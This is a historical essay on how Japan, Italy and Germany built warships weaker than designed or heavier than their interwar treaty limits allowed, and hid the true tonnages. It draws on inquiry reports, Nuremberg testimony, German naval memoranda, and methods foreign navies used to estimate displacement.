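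Kobayashi reports that waves near Japan in a typhoon almost always had a height-to-length ratio close to one-tenth. The inquiry's average ratios were somewhat lower. For a wind of 40 metres per second, which it expected about ten times a year, it gave waves 180 metres long and 11 to 14 metres high, a ratio of one-thirteenth to one-sixteenth. These were still much steeper than the waves the designers had used.

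Welding was, in Kobayashi's words, "not the immediate cause" of the two destroyers losing their bows, but the inquiry found that ships with welded main structures were often too weak. Japanese yards had started welding to save weight, as German yards had, before they understood how to design welded joints. The navy went back to riveting the parts that carried the main loads.

### Rebuilding the fleet

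After *Tomozuru* capsized, the navy drew up a plan for each ship in turn and did the work in 1934 and 1935. (Navypedia dates the rebuilding of the *Chidori* class to late 1936, but *Chidori* was running trials in its new form by the end of 1934.) Designers also started again on the ships then under construction. The increases were large, even for ships that nobody had expected to cause trouble:

| Ships | Loading condition | Before (tonnes) | After (tonnes) | Increase |
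| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Chidori* class | Full load or trial | 737 | 815 | 11 per cent |
| No. 1 class submarine chasers | Trial | 284 | 383 | 35 per cent |
| Carrier *Ryūjō* | Normal | 10,150 | 12,732 | 25 per cent |

The *Chidori*s lost two knots and nearly half their range, and the submarine chasers lost three knots. *Ryūjō* had four of its twelve 5-inch guns removed.

A second committee, under Admiral Seizō Kobayashi, studied the typhoon damage for five months and reported in April 1936. The yards then stripped almost all the plating and decks from most of the small ships. They cut the bridges free and propped them on logs while they strengthened the hulls underneath. Rear Admiral Keiji Fukuda directed the work with Yuzuru Hiraga, the designer of *Yūbari*, who was by then a professor in Tokyo.

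The yards had done most of the strengthening by the end of 1936 but did not finish until the end of 1938, more than four years after the capsizing. *Mogami* and its sister ships went through the same programme. Many ships were therefore in dock during the period when naval officers expected a crisis over the end of the treaties. Kobayashi gives no figure for the cost of the work and says only that the government wanted to keep it down.

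### What the public learned

The navy could not hide that *Tomozuru* had capsized. The Evening Post's *All Hands Lost* (1934) carried the news in New Zealand the next day and called the ship a "527 tonner", the design figure. The Waikato Times' *Japanese Tragedy* (1934) gave it 7,000 horsepower instead of the real 11,000. A week later a British MP asked whether the Admiralty knew how a Japanese ship "of advanced design" had stayed afloat after turning over, and whether British ships were as well divided into watertight compartments. The Admiralty knew only what the newspapers had printed, according to the reply in Hansard (1934).

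The navy concealed much more about the typhoon. The Auckland Star's *Fierce Typhoon* (1935) reported one sailor dead and 54 swept overboard, but blamed a collision between four destroyers and an aircraft carrier. The navy kept secret the broken bows, their cause, the repairs, and even the weather records. Foreign navies therefore did not learn that Japan's newest destroyers were too weak or that the repairs would add weight.

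### How far the treaty was to blame

In both case studies, Kobayashi partly blames the treaties, arguing that limits on total tonnage pushed the navy to put as many guns as possible on each ship at the expense of the hull. This is largely right for *Tomozuru*. The navy designed the ship to fit under the 600-ton line after the treaty's limit on total destroyer tonnage had ruled out a 1,000-ton ship for the same work.

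The argument is weaker for the two destroyers that broke. The Special class entered service in 1928, so it was designed before the London treaty of 1930 limited destroyers. The Washington Treaty allowed Japan to build any number of destroyers of up to 10,000 tons each. Japan's low ratio in battleships may have made the navy want stronger destroyers, but no tonnage rule forced it to build their bows so lightly.

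The treaty does not explain the submarine chasers' problems either. They displaced under 300 tons and would have been exempt at twice that weight, yet they needed nearly 100 tonnes more after *Tomozuru* capsized. An older destroyer, *Sawarabi*, had also capsized in December 1932, drowning 104 men. She dated from 1924, when no treaty limited Japan's total destroyer tonnage.

The United States also lost ships to capsizing. Brown describes the loss of three American destroyers in a Pacific typhoon in December 1944, two of which, *Hull* and *Monaghan*, still had at least 70 per cent of their fuel. *Dewey*, a sister of *Hull*, rolled to 75 degrees and survived only because its forward funnel fell overboard, reducing its weight and wind resistance. *Dewey* had been 155 tons under the limit for most destroyers when new, so leaving treaty tonnage unused did not make a ship safe. But the wind that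 sank *Hull* reached 110 knots. Kojima puts the wind off Sasebo on the night *Tomozuru* capsized at about 44 knots, which pushes on a ship with less than a sixth of the force.

The Tomozuru case study blames both the officers who demanded the weapons and the shipbuilders who accepted the demands. The navy had warnings before both accidents. The Maizuru yard reported the high centre of gravity before *Chidori* went on trial. In July 1935, two months before the typhoon, the Special-class destroyer *Murakumo* came back from a fast run in heavy seas with wrinkled plating. The major who examined it reported a serious lack of strength and advised the navy to reconsider sending the class on the manoeuvres. His superior refused because he feared embarrassment so soon before the manoeuvres, and the navy strengthened only *Murakumo*.

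## Italy's heavy cruisers and battleships

Italy knowingly built its four *Zara*-class cruisers overweight, whereas much of the excess weight in Japan's cruisers came from bad estimates. The Italian navy wanted thick armour and found that a 10,000-ton ship could not combine it with eight 8-inch guns and a speed of 32 knots. It built the ships anyway, at 11,300 to 11,700 tons, and declared them at 10,000. In 1934 it did much the same with two battleships.

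### *Trento* and *Trieste*

Italy ordered its first two treaty cruisers in April 1924, the same year France began its first pair. According to the Italian navy's official history of 1967, reprinted in Trentoincina's *Descrizione tecnica ufficiale dell'Incrociatore Trento*, the designers, under General Filippo Bonfiglietti, had to keep strictly to 10,000 English tons. Like designers in other navies at the time, they gave up protection for speed, giving the ships engines of 150,000 horsepower and a belt only 70 mm (2.8 inches) thick.

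The history lists what each part of both ships weighed when they left the builders. The items add up to 10,166 tonnes for *Trento* and 10,251 for *Trieste*. The limit of 10,000 long tons equals 10,160 tonnes, so *Trento* was about six tons over it and *Trieste* about 90. Machinery made up 23 per cent of *Trento*'s weight and armour less than 9 per cent.

Other references put the two ships at about 10,340 tons, and even that may be low. *Trento* weighed 13,334 tons at full load and carried about 2,200 tons of oil, which leaves 11,120 tons, including reserve feedwater. The same subtraction for *Zara* leaves about 300 tons more than its standard displacement. *Trento* had twelve boilers to *Zara*'s eight, so its difference might be 450 tons, which would make its standard displacement about 10,700 tons. However, the full-load figure may include equipment from later refits. An excess of a few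 hundred tons is consistent with a design that the navy meant to be legal but that came out overweight.

Both ships reached 35.6 knots on trials with less than half their fuel, but managed about 31 in service. *La "minaccia" navale francese negli anni venti e trenta del XX secolo* (Ramoino, 2011) reports that the specialist press was harsh and that some writers called ships of this type "tin cruisers". The official history calls these fast, unprotected ships "an absurdity and an error", but adds that the two stood up rather well to numerous hits in the war.

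### Armour for the *Zara* class

Some Italian officers had reached the same verdict while *Trento* and *Trieste* were still under construction. They asked for a ship with a belt 200 mm thick and the same eight guns, and accepted a speed of 32 knots. According to Navypedia, the first design came out almost 4,000 tons over the limit. The naval command agreed to exceed the limit but told the designers to save weight wherever they could:

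- They reduced the belt to 150 mm. At about 220 tons per inch, this saved some 430 tons.
- They left out the torpedo tubes.
- They replaced the high, continuous upper deck of the *Trento*s with a lower hull and a short raised bow. This saved several hundred tons but made the ships worse in rough seas.
- They used lighter machinery, developed for Italy's small fast cruisers, with two propellers instead of four.

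These changes removed about 2,500 tons and left the design about 1,500 tons too heavy.

| | *Trento* class | *Zara* class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ships | 2 | 4 |
| Completed | 1928–29 | 1931–32 |
| Declared (tons) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual standard displacement (tons) | about 10,000–10,350, possibly 10,700 | *Fiume* 11,326; *Pola* 11,545; *Zara* 11,680; *Gorizia* 11,712 |
| Excess over declared (tons) | up to 350, possibly 700 | 1,326–1,712 |
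| Weight of armour (tonnes) | 888 | about 2,700 |
| Belt (mm) | 70 | 150 |
| Armour deck (mm) | 50 | 70 |
| Horsepower | 150,000 | 95,000 |
| Speed on trials (knots) | 35.6 | 33–35 |

The finished *Zara*s averaged 1,566 tons over the limit, almost exactly the excess in the plans. Before the yards laid the first keel in April 1929, the Italian designers therefore knew roughly how far each ship would break the treaty. The builders of *Nachi*, by contrast, missed even their revised estimate by 8 per cent.

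The armour accounts for all of the excess over the treaty limit. A *Zara* carried about 1,800 tonnes more armour than a *Trento*, and without that extra weight *Zara* would have weighed about 9,900 tons. The *Zara*s lost less speed than their lower horsepower would imply. They could still make about 30 knots in service, close to the real speed of the *Trento*s.

France showed that a better-protected cruiser was possible within the treaty rules when it laid down *Algérie* in 1931 at about 10,000 tons, with a belt usually given as 110 mm. The Italians wanted armour that could stop another heavy cruiser's shells, and at most ranges 110 mm was not enough. Their thicker belt did not protect against larger guns. In March 1941, off Cape Matapan in Greece, three British battleships destroyed *Zara* and *Fiume* at close range after the two cruisers had gone back to help *Pola*, which a torpedo had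 stopped. *Pola* sank the same night.

### What other countries heard

Italy had no treaty duty to report the weight of its cruisers, so the declared 10,000 tons was just the figure the navy published. Understating the weight gained Italy no extra ships, because no treaty limited its total cruiser tonnage. Unlike Japan's false weights, which made room for more cruisers, Italy's only hid how strong each ship was.

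Italy also had a lawful way to build these ships at their true weight. A warship above 10,000 tons counted as a capital ship, and Italy, unlike Japan in 1935, could still build capital ships. Under the replacement table at ibiblio, Italy could lay down 35,000 tons of them in 1927 and another 35,000 in 1929. In a note to the table, Italy reserved the right to divide this tonnage as it saw fit, as long as no ship exceeded 35,000 tons and the total stayed within its allowance. The four *Zara*s weighed 46,263 tons together. Declaring them as capital ships would have used about two-thirds of the 70,000 tons, more than a battleship of the maximum size. Italy would also have had to send France their displacement and dimensions.

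According to Navypedia, the Italian navy first rated the *Zara*s as light cruisers, then as armoured cruisers, to distinguish them from the *Trento*s, and later as heavy cruisers. Readers of the official lists could see that Italy claimed much more armour for the *Zara*s than for the *Trento*s on the same tonnage.

Foreign navies nevertheless went on using the declared weight. The US Navy data sheet at East Carolina University very probably describes the *Zara* class, since its cruiser has a length and beam within three inches of the *Zara*'s. The sheet lists 10,000 tons and 1,450 tons of oil, but the real ships were up to 1,700 tons heavier and carried about 900 tons more oil. British dockyard inspectors got a closer look at *Gorizia* in 1936, when it put into Gibraltar for repairs. In 2011 Ramoino's article in the Italian navy's historical bulletin still listed all seven Italian heavy cruisers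 at 10,000 tons.

### *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto*

Italy did not use its right to build battleships in the 1920s. *The Littorio class*, an Italian account of the ships, describes the navy's early plan for three battleships of 23,000 tons, each with six 15-inch guns. All three would have fitted within 70,000 tons, and two could always have been in service while the third was in dock. The navy also studied larger ships with 16-inch guns. It dropped the smaller type after the London conference of 1930 refused to lower the 35,000-ton limit.

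By 1932 Germany had launched the armoured ship *Deutschland* and France had begun *Dunkerque*, a battleship of about 26,000 tons. Mussolini's government decided to answer with two battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. General Umberto Pugliese, the head of the naval engineers, directed the design, which took about two years.

The navy could not fit the battleship it wanted into 35,000 tons. In July 1934, when the design office asked the two shipbuilders to refine the hull form, Admiral Domenico Cavagnari, the Undersecretary of the Navy, authorised an excess of about 3,000 tons and ordered it kept secret. Cavagnari ran the navy from day to day because Mussolini was his own navy minister. *The Littorio class* adds that the studies reached 40,000 tons, well beyond what Cavagnari had approved, but does not state whether he knew.

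Italy laid down the battleships *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto* on 28 October 1934. The day before, the naval correspondent of *The Times* reported that each ship would displace 35,000 tons and carry 16-inch guns, and warned that no existing British battleship could overtake them or fight them on equal terms. The *Gisborne Times* carried his report in New Zealand as *Sea Terror* (1934). He had the declared tonnage right, but the ships were to have 15-inch guns. Italy had no design for a 16-inch gun and had chosen the smaller one to avoid delay.

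*Littorio* had a standard displacement of 40,081 long tons (40,724 tonnes) and *Vittorio Veneto* 39,877 long tons (40,517 tonnes). Some references print *Littorio*'s figure in tonnes as if it were in long tons, which overstates the ship's displacement by more than 600 tons.

| Ship | Declared (tons) | Authorised in secret (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess over declared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
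| *Littorio* | 35,000 | about 38,000 | 40,081 | 5,081 (14.5 per cent) |
| *Vittorio Veneto* | 35,000 | about 38,000 | 39,877 | 4,877 (13.9 per cent) |

Each *Littorio*-class ship had nine 15-inch guns, a 280 mm armour belt behind a 70 mm outer plate, and 128,200-horsepower engines for a speed of 30 knots. *King George V* and *North Carolina*, which also exceeded 35,000 tons, were about 3,400 tons lighter and two knots slower. Small weight savings would not have brought the Italian ships within the 35,000-ton limit. A triple turret with its barbette weighed about 2,100 tons in *Nelson*. Leaving out one turret of that weight would have removed a third of *Littorio*'s main guns and still left the ship about 3,000 tons over the limit.

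### The limits on the battleships

The Washington Treaty still bound Italy when the yards laid the keels. It forbade signatories to build a capital ship above 35,000 tons, not just to put one into service, so Italy was in breach from the start. Italy's reservation about using its tonnage freely expressly kept the 35,000-ton maximum for each ship. Italy also had to report each ship's displacement when construction began. At that stage, 35,000 tons might normally pass for an honest estimate, but the Undersecretary had approved the excess three months earlier.

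The breach ended after 26 months because Italy had no tonnage limit from 1 January 1937, while both ships were still under construction. In 1938, before joining the new London treaty, Italy began two more ships of the class, *Roma* and *Impero*. *Roma* displaced 40,345 tons without breaking any agreement, and Italy never finished *Impero*.

When Italy joined the treaty on 2 December 1938, the limit was 45,000 tons, so all four ships were legal at their true weights. By the time the first two entered service in the spring of 1940, Britain and France were at war with Germany and the system of naval limits had collapsed.

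Italy could therefore have waited until 1937 and built the same battleships lawfully. But in July 1934, five months before Japan gave notice to end the Washington Treaty, Italy could not count on this. Waiting would also have left France for longer with the only new battleships in the Mediterranean.

### Why Italy exceeded the limits

Italian planners saw France as their main rival. The Washington treaty had given the two navies equal capital-ship tonnage, which the French resented. Ramoino quotes Georges Leygues, the French navy minister, who rejected parity in 1923 because France had coasts on three seas and a large empire to protect. Each country then watched the other's shipyards, and each built seven heavy cruisers. Ramoino thinks the Italians greatly overrated the danger, because France cared most about containing Germany and had to keep ships in the Atlantic and the colonies, while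 Italy could keep its whole fleet in the Mediterranean.

His count of cruisers supports his argument, and the ships' true weights strengthen it. He treats the seven Italian ships as practically equal to the seven French ones, but he uses the nominal 10,000 tons, which does not reflect the extra armour of the four *Zara*s. Rivalry better explains why Italy built so many ships than why four of them were overweight. Another cruiser within the treaty limit would also have answered the French, and the *Trento*s, ordered to match a French pair, stayed close to that limit. The *Zara*s came out of an argument among Italian officers over speed and armour. The officers who favoured speed won again soon afterwards with *Bolzano*, a faster, thinly armoured cruiser developed from the *Trento*s.

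The battleships have a more direct link with France. *The Littorio class* attributes the decision to *Dunkerque*, the principle of parity and Mussolini's pursuit of prestige. It explains the secret 3,000 tons on technical grounds, saying that the qualities the navy required would not fit within the limit.

The Italian ships' excess weight was in armour and guns, and in the battleships also in the engines and hull needed to carry them at 30 knots. The ships' short range saved almost nothing in treaty tons, because standard displacement left out fuel. The *Trento*s could steam about 4,500 nautical miles at 15 or 16 knots and the *Zara*s about 5,200, while American cruisers could go about twice as far. Ramoino considers the *Trento*s suited to quick actions in the Mediterranean rather than to hunting merchant ships in the oceans.

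Another explanation is that Italian officers believed other navies were cheating too. When the Italians finished the *Zara* design in 1928, this would have been mostly wrong. American cruisers were coming out light, British ones were just under the limit, and French ones were close to it. Japan's *Nachi* was far over, but it entered service only that November, and Japan kept its trial weight secret. By 1934 the officers would have been right about Japan, an unlikely enemy for Italy, but still wrong about France, whose *Dunkerque* was more than 8,000 tons below the battleship limit.

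## Germany's declared and actual tonnages

France built *Dunkerque* to outclass Germany's new armoured ships, which were already heavier than the Treaty of Versailles allowed. Germany replied with two battleships that each weighed over 5,000 tons more than it told Britain. The evidence for Germany is better than for Japan or Italy because the Allies captured the German navy's papers, including a table of true and reported tonnages, and questioned its former commander, Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, under oath at Nuremberg in May 1946.

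### The Versailles limit

Article 190 of the Treaty of Versailles, in the copy at the Mazal Library, limited new armoured ships to 10,000 tons, destroyers to 800 and torpedo boats to 200. It did not define the ton or specify what load to count in a ship's tonnage.

The missing definition mattered a great deal for *Deutschland*, the first of the armoured ships, because its long range required a lot of fuel. If it carried 2,500 tons of oil, a rule that counted half the fuel would limit the rest of the ship to 8,750 tons, while the Washington definition, which Germany could use from 1923, would allow the full 10,000. Whether the treaty meant long tons or metric ones made a difference of only 160 tons.

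All three *Deutschland*-class ships exceeded 10,000 tons even in standard displacement, the more lenient measure. The usually published figures are about 10,600 tons for *Deutschland*, 11,550 for *Admiral Scheer* and 12,340 for *Admiral Graf Spee*, or 6, 16 and 23 per cent over the limit. *Deutschland*'s excess could have been a design error, but *Graf Spee*'s is harder to explain that way, because *Deutschland* had been afloat for more than a year when the yard laid *Graf Spee*'s keel in 1932, and the navy could measure its actual displacement.

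Raeder confirmed the total at Nuremberg. According to the trial record published by the International Military Tribunal (1948), his defense had submitted an affidavit by Vice Admiral Lohmann that gave the three ships' combined tonnage as 30,000 tons. Raeder noticed the error, and his lawyer, Walter Siemers, corrected the figure to about 34,000.

Germany began these ships without Allied supervision. The naval control commission had left Kiel in 1925, four years before the yard laid *Deutschland*'s keel. Raeder, the only source for this story, told the court that a British officer had said on leaving, "You did not say a single word of truth", and had thanked the Germans for lying so skilfully that the commission could accept it.

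### Thirty-five per cent of the British fleet

The Anglo-German notes of June 1935 replaced these limits with 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage, applied in principle to each category. Lohmann put the battleship allowance at 183,750 tons, which is 35 per cent of the 525,000 tons that the Washington Treaty allowed Britain. The three armoured ships counted toward this allowance.

Under a ratio, understating one ship's tonnage also understates the fleet's total. If each German battleship weighed 20 per cent more than its declared tonnage, a fleet declared at 35 per cent of the British one would actually be 42 per cent. On an allowance of 183,750 tons, the excess would be 36,750 tons, more than the tonnage of one battleship of the maximum size.

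The best source for the true weights is a naval high command memorandum of 18 February 1938, which prosecutors numbered C-23. Harvard Law School Library's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* has an English translation. The memorandum lists the "actual" displacement and draught of each battleship beside the "notified" figures that Germany had given Britain. The table below combines these figures with later published ones.

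| Class | Ships finished | Entered service | Declared (tons) | Actual standard displacement (tons) | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Deutschland* | 3 | 1933–36 | 10,000 | 10,600–12,340 | 6–23 per cent |
| *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* | 2 | 1938–39 | 26,000 | 31,300–31,550 | 20–21 per cent |
| *Admiral Hipper* | 3 | 1939–40 | 10,000 | about 14,000 | about 40 per cent |
| *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* | 2 | 1940–41 | 35,000 | 41,700–43,300 | 19–24 per cent |

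The memorandum covers only battleships, so the figure for the *Hipper*-class heavy cruisers comes from later reference works and is less certain. The figure of more than 16,000 tons in some accounts is probably the German "construction displacement", which includes about half the fuel.

With the memorandum's weights and Raeder's 34,000 tons for the armoured ships, the battleship account looks like this:

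| | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three armoured ships | 30,000 | 34,000 |
| *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* | 52,000 | 62,600 |
| *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* | 70,000 | 83,400 |
| Total | 152,000 | 180,000 |
| Left from 183,750 | 31,750 | 3,750 |

The false figures understated the battleships' tonnage by 28,000 tons. On paper Germany could still build another battleship of 31,750 tons, but its true tonnage left almost no room. Germany laid down no more battleships before it renounced the agreement in April 1939. Raeder testified that Germany had not exceeded its total before the war, and the figures support him for battleships. Siemers told the court that the agreement allowed Germany to build 146,000 tons. That is exactly the true weight of the four battleships in the memorandum, so he or the transcript must have confused the allowance with the ships' weight.

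The false weights had more effect on the heavy cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 allowed Britain 146,800 tons, and 35 per cent of that was 51,380 tons, enough for five cruisers of 10,000 tons. Germany began five ships of the *Hipper* class. At about 14,000 tons each, they would have totalled 70,000 tons, or 48 per cent of the British figure, and only three would have fitted within 51,380 tons. Germany completed only three, never finished *Seydlitz*, and sold the incomplete *Lützow* to the Soviet Union in 1940.

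Destroyers followed the same pattern. Papers Past's *The German Navy*, a London dispatch of January 1936, reported that Germany was about to launch sixteen of 1,625 tons each. Later reference works put these ships at about 2,200 tons each, or some 9,000 tons more for the group.

The prosecution also accused Germany of exceeding its 45 per cent allowance for submarines. It quoted an essay from the files of two German naval historians, Admirals Assmann and Gladisch, which stated that Germany could have had about 55 boats by 1938 but had completed or was building 118. Siemers pointed out that the essay's footnote cited a budget document of 1942. Raeder suggested that the 118 included boats the navy planned only after Britain had agreed to a 100 per cent allowance at the end of 1938. The figures support his suggestion, because if 55 boats made up 45 per cent, 118 boats of the same average size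 made up 97 per cent.

### Why the figures for *Bismarck* differ

Published standard displacements for *Bismarck* range from about 41,700 long tons to 43,978 tonnes. The different units account for part of the gap. *Bismarck Weights*, a page on the KBismarck website, lists the finished ship's weights item by item, which makes it possible to explain the rest.

| Step | Added (tonnes) | Running total (tonnes) |
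| --- | --- | --- |
| Figure in the 1938 memorandum, 41,700, read as tonnes | | 41,700 |
| Converting long tons to tonnes | 669 | 42,369 |
| Weight gained between February 1938 and completion | 944 | 43,313 |
| Drinking and washing water | 665 | 43,978 |

The memorandum's column is headed "type displacement", a German navy measure that left out the crew's water. The first total to compare with the finished ship is therefore 43,313 tonnes. The growth figure of 944 tonnes depends on the navy having measured the ship the same way both times.

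The treaty definition includes fresh water for the crew, so 43,978 tonnes, or about 43,280 long tons, is the better figure for standard displacement. It may be slightly low, because it leaves out 275 tonnes of lubricating oil, which the Washington definition did not exclude. By this figure, *Bismarck* exceeded its declared displacement by about 8,300 tons. If *Tirpitz* weighed the same, Germany's battleships would have totalled almost exactly the 183,750 tons allowed.

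### The order of June 1934

*Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* began as the fourth and fifth armoured ships. According to *Historical Background*, a design history on the same website, the yards laid their keels on 14 February 1934 to a design that was larger and better protected than the first three ships but had the same six 11-inch guns. Raeder wanted a third turret, for a total of nine guns. Hitler at first refused because he did not want to upset Britain before negotiating with it.

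Raeder's handwritten note of a June 1934 conversation with Hitler survives, and the French history website PHDN has a translation. Hitler ordered that no one speak of a displacement of 25,000 to 26,000 tons, "but only of improved 10,000-ton ships". He also forbade any mention of a speed above 26 knots. The Treaty of Versailles still limited these ships to 10,000 tons, so this was an order to hide a ship two and a half times the legal size.

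Siemers asked Raeder whether every expert in a foreign admiralty would see, as soon as he sighted the ship, that 10,000 tons had become 26,000. Raeder answered, "Yes, of course." The presiding judge then told Siemers to stop putting answers into the witness's mouth. Raeder's answer also covered only the difference between 10,000 and 26,000 tons, which nobody could have hidden for long. He did not say that an observer could tell 26,000 tons from 31,300, the difference that Germany did conceal from Britain.

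Raeder gave two reasons for the secrecy. Navies usually announced new types as late as possible, and Hitler did not want the ships' size and speed to attract attention during the talks with Britain. The second reason is easier to believe because the note records Hitler's order.

The yards stopped work, cleared the slipways and began again on a larger hull in May and June 1935. On 13 November, Captain Erwin Wassner, the German naval attaché in London, sent the Admiralty the official particulars. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025) reproduces them from the German archives as 26,000 tons standard, with a waterline length of 226 metres, a beam of 30 metres and a mean draught of 7.5 metres. The 1938 memorandum gives the same length and beam but a draught of 8.55 metres.

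Wassner also reported that the yards had laid the keels on 14 February 1934, which was when they had laid down the ships they had since abandoned. It is unclear why he gave that date. It made the 26,000-ton ships look older than they were and put their start at a time when the Treaty of Versailles forbade them.

### Protection or attack

Raeder did not dispute that the tonnages reported to Britain were false. He argued that the extra weight made the ships harder to sink but added nothing to their power to attack. Siemers submitted an affidavit by Wilhelm Süchting, a former director of Blohm & Voss, the Hamburg yard that built *Bismarck*. Süchting explained that, while designers drew the plans, the navy kept asking for heavier armour and more watertight compartments, with bulkheads only about ten metres apart.

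Raeder added that Germany would have only a few battleships and wanted each to survive as much damage as possible. Its designers had not built a heavy warship for a long time and lacked experience. He also said that the extra weight harmed the navy, because deeper ships had trouble in the shallow mouths of the Elbe, Weser and Jade.

Some of the evidence fits this account. Raeder's note of June 1934, written long before his trial, describes the increase in displacement as "defensive weapons". In the finished *Bismarck*, armour weighed 19,082 tonnes, or 43 per cent of standard displacement, while the guns, mountings and rangefinders weighed 4,744 tonnes. Without the guns, mountings, rangefinders and turret armour, the ship would still have been about 2,000 tons over its declared displacement.

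The distinction between protection and attack doesn't work well under a weight limit, though, because a navy that exceeds the limit can have thick armour without giving up guns or speed. *Bismarck*'s guns also grew, from eight of 33 cm (13 inches) in the first plan of 1934 to eight of 38 cm (15 inches) in the finished ship, which had to be heavier to carry them.

While Siemers was reading out the affidavit, the president interrupted him to say that "it does not matter what the technical reasons are." Siemers replied that breaching a treaty was a crime only if it served a plan for aggressive war. He also argued that the powers had settled the matter in June 1938 by raising the battleship limit to 45,000 tons.

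That argument is partly valid for the limit on a single ship. The 1935 notes set no such limit, and the 35,000-ton maximum applied to Germany only from November 1937, when *Bismarck* had been under construction for more than a year. But a higher limit did not correct the false figures or the total counted under the 35 per cent ratio. Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, the British prosecutor, also pointed out that the 1937 agreement let a party depart from its limits only if it told the other.

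In cross-examination, Maxwell-Fyfe asked Raeder why Germany had not told Britain that the ships had come out 20 per cent heavier for defensive reasons. Raeder answered, "I cannot tell you that today." Maxwell-Fyfe then read him the end of the 1938 memorandum. It advised against reporting a larger tonnage than Britain, Russia or Japan would probably publish soon, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race. Raeder agreed that this was the reason but said it concerned future ships. He added that the navy had not wanted to seem to be increasing its ships' offensive power.

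The prosecution treated the false tonnages as part of twenty years of deception and used them to introduce evidence of planning for war against Britain. In a note of June 1934, Raeder recorded his view that Germany must later develop its fleet *gegen England*. The prosecution translated this as "to oppose England", but Raeder insisted he meant only that Germany should keep up with British designs. The false tonnages alone are weaker evidence of such planning, because Japan and Italy also understated the weight of their ships.

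The Tribunal found that Germany had "falsified by 20 percent" the displacement of its capital ships (PHDN). It considered the breaches important because of the motive for rearmament, and it convicted Raeder and sentenced him to life imprisonment. Both the Tribunal and Süchting linked the false figures to the duty, under the 1937 agreement, to report ships four months before starting work. But yards had begun all four battleships before Britain and Germany signed that agreement, and Germany had sent the false figure for *Scharnhorst* in 1935, under the earlier Anglo-German notes.

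### How much of the excess Germany planned

Most of *Scharnhorst*'s growth was deliberate. Raeder testified that Hitler first approved 18,000 to 19,000 tons, and that the navy knew a third turret would bring the ship to 25,000 or 26,000. The ship was therefore at least 8,000 tons over the Versailles limit by order, and about 16,000 tons over it once Hitler allowed the turret. (*Historical Background* dates this decision to 27 June 1934. Raeder dated it to March 1935, and a navy budget official gave the same month for the start of construction in a 1944 lecture.)

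The next 5,300 tons, the part hidden from Britain, probably came mostly from changes during design. Raeder said that the navy had never intended to enlarge the ships by 20 per cent, and that Germany had reported only the original design figure. Even if this is true, the navy probably knew that the figure was out of date when Wassner reported 26,000 tons. The yards had been working on the new hulls for five or six months, and the designers needed detailed weights by then to order steel and armour. The navy certainly knew by February 1938 but did not correct the figure.

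More of *Bismarck*'s excess seems to have been in the plans from the start. In 1934 the designers found that the armour the navy wanted would not fit within 35,000 tons, so they thinned it. After the navy switched to 38 cm guns in 1935, the design studies ranged from 39,000 to 43,000 tons. The study closest to the finished ship had a 320 mm belt, a hull 243 metres long and 36 metres wide, and a displacement of 41,000 tons. The navy placed the building contract in November 1935.

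*Historical Background* does not specify whether these figures include fuel. If they are standard displacements, the study already included 6,000 of the 6,700 tons of excess recorded in 1938. German designers also used construction displacement, which was about 3,800 tons more than standard in the finished *Bismarck*. If the 41,000 tons is a construction displacement, the study was only about 2,200 tons over the limit, and the other 4,500 tons came later. One of the lighter studies, with a 290 mm belt, would then have been almost legal at about 35,200 tons. The finished ship had the thicker belt, so on either reading the navy chose protection over compliance.

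The navy prepared false figures for the battleships planned after *Bismarck* before any construction began, so last-minute changes cannot explain the understated weights. The 1938 memorandum lists a design of 56,200 tons and three possible weights to report to Britain (46,850, 45,000 and 43,000 tons), each with its own false draught. The first is almost exactly the true weight divided by 1.2. In June 1938 the limit became 45,000 tons, which the planned ships would have exceeded by 11,200 tons. Germany laid the first keels in the summer of 1939, and the outbreak of war soon stopped the work.

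## How foreign warships were weighed from outside

Other powers could not board a ship to weigh it, so they had to rely on what they could see, calculate or learn from conversation. Any foreign constructor (a naval architect in government service) could calculate a ship's displacement from its reported dimensions and compare the result with the reported tonnage. For the battleships planned after *Bismarck*, the German navy therefore prepared a false draught to go with each false weight.

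### What an observer had to go on

The best starting point was the set of dimensions that the owner reported or published, although photographs could confirm only the length and beam.

Naval attachés, the officers posted to embassies, saw ships and shipyards under conditions set by their hosts. The Admiralty's *Interrogation of Survivors* (1941), based on questioning *Bismarck*'s crew, repeats a story that the Germans caught the Japanese attaché taking pictures with a miniature camera. This was said to have happened during an official visit by friendly attachés while the ship was in the yard.

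Port visits let foreign officers see warships more closely. On 8 August 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, about 1,700 tons over its declared weight, and the German armoured ship *Admiral Graf Spee*, about 2,300 tons over, were at Kiel for a naval review, along with the British cruiser *Neptune*. A British officer in a boat could have read *Gorizia*'s draught marks, but he would not have known the exact shape of the hull or how much oil was on board, and uncertainty about either could hide most of the excess.

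Trial speeds were even less useful. A ship 20 per cent heavier than declared needs about 13 per cent more power to reach the same speed. On the same power it is about 4 per cent slower, or 1.2 knots at 30 knots. A fast trial was also poor evidence of a ship's weight because navies ran trials with ships lightly loaded, as Japan did with the *Myōkō* class.

Constructors could also compare a foreign ship with their own designs. They knew what guns, armour and engines weighed, so they could judge whether the ship was possible on its declared tonnage. This method did not rely on the owner reporting draught honestly, but it could mislead if the owner had better steel, lighter engines or more welding.

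### *Gorizia* in dry dock

After the review, *Gorizia* sailed for home by way of Tangier. On the night of 24 August, soon after it left Tangier, a tank of aviation petrol in the bow exploded. The ship reached Gibraltar the next day, where the British dockyard put it in dry dock and finished temporary repairs by 9 September.

A dry dock removes both doubts that an officer in a boat would have had. The ship must settle evenly on the blocks, so the dockmaster reads its draught marks as it comes in. He also needs a fair idea of how much liquid is in the tanks. Once the dock is empty, surveyors can measure the hull's cross-sections and calculate its volume up to the waterline. On a ship of *Gorizia*'s size, an error of an inch in the draught changes the result by about 66 tons, so the excess of 1,712 tons was equivalent to an error of 26 inches.

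The British concluded that the ship was over 10,000 tons. According to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a naval history blog, dockyard workers and naval staff could easily see that it was much heavier and better armoured than the published figures indicated, and they quietly reported this to their superiors. The blog doesn't give their weight estimate or describe how they measured it, so the steps above are what a dockyard could do, not necessarily what this one did.

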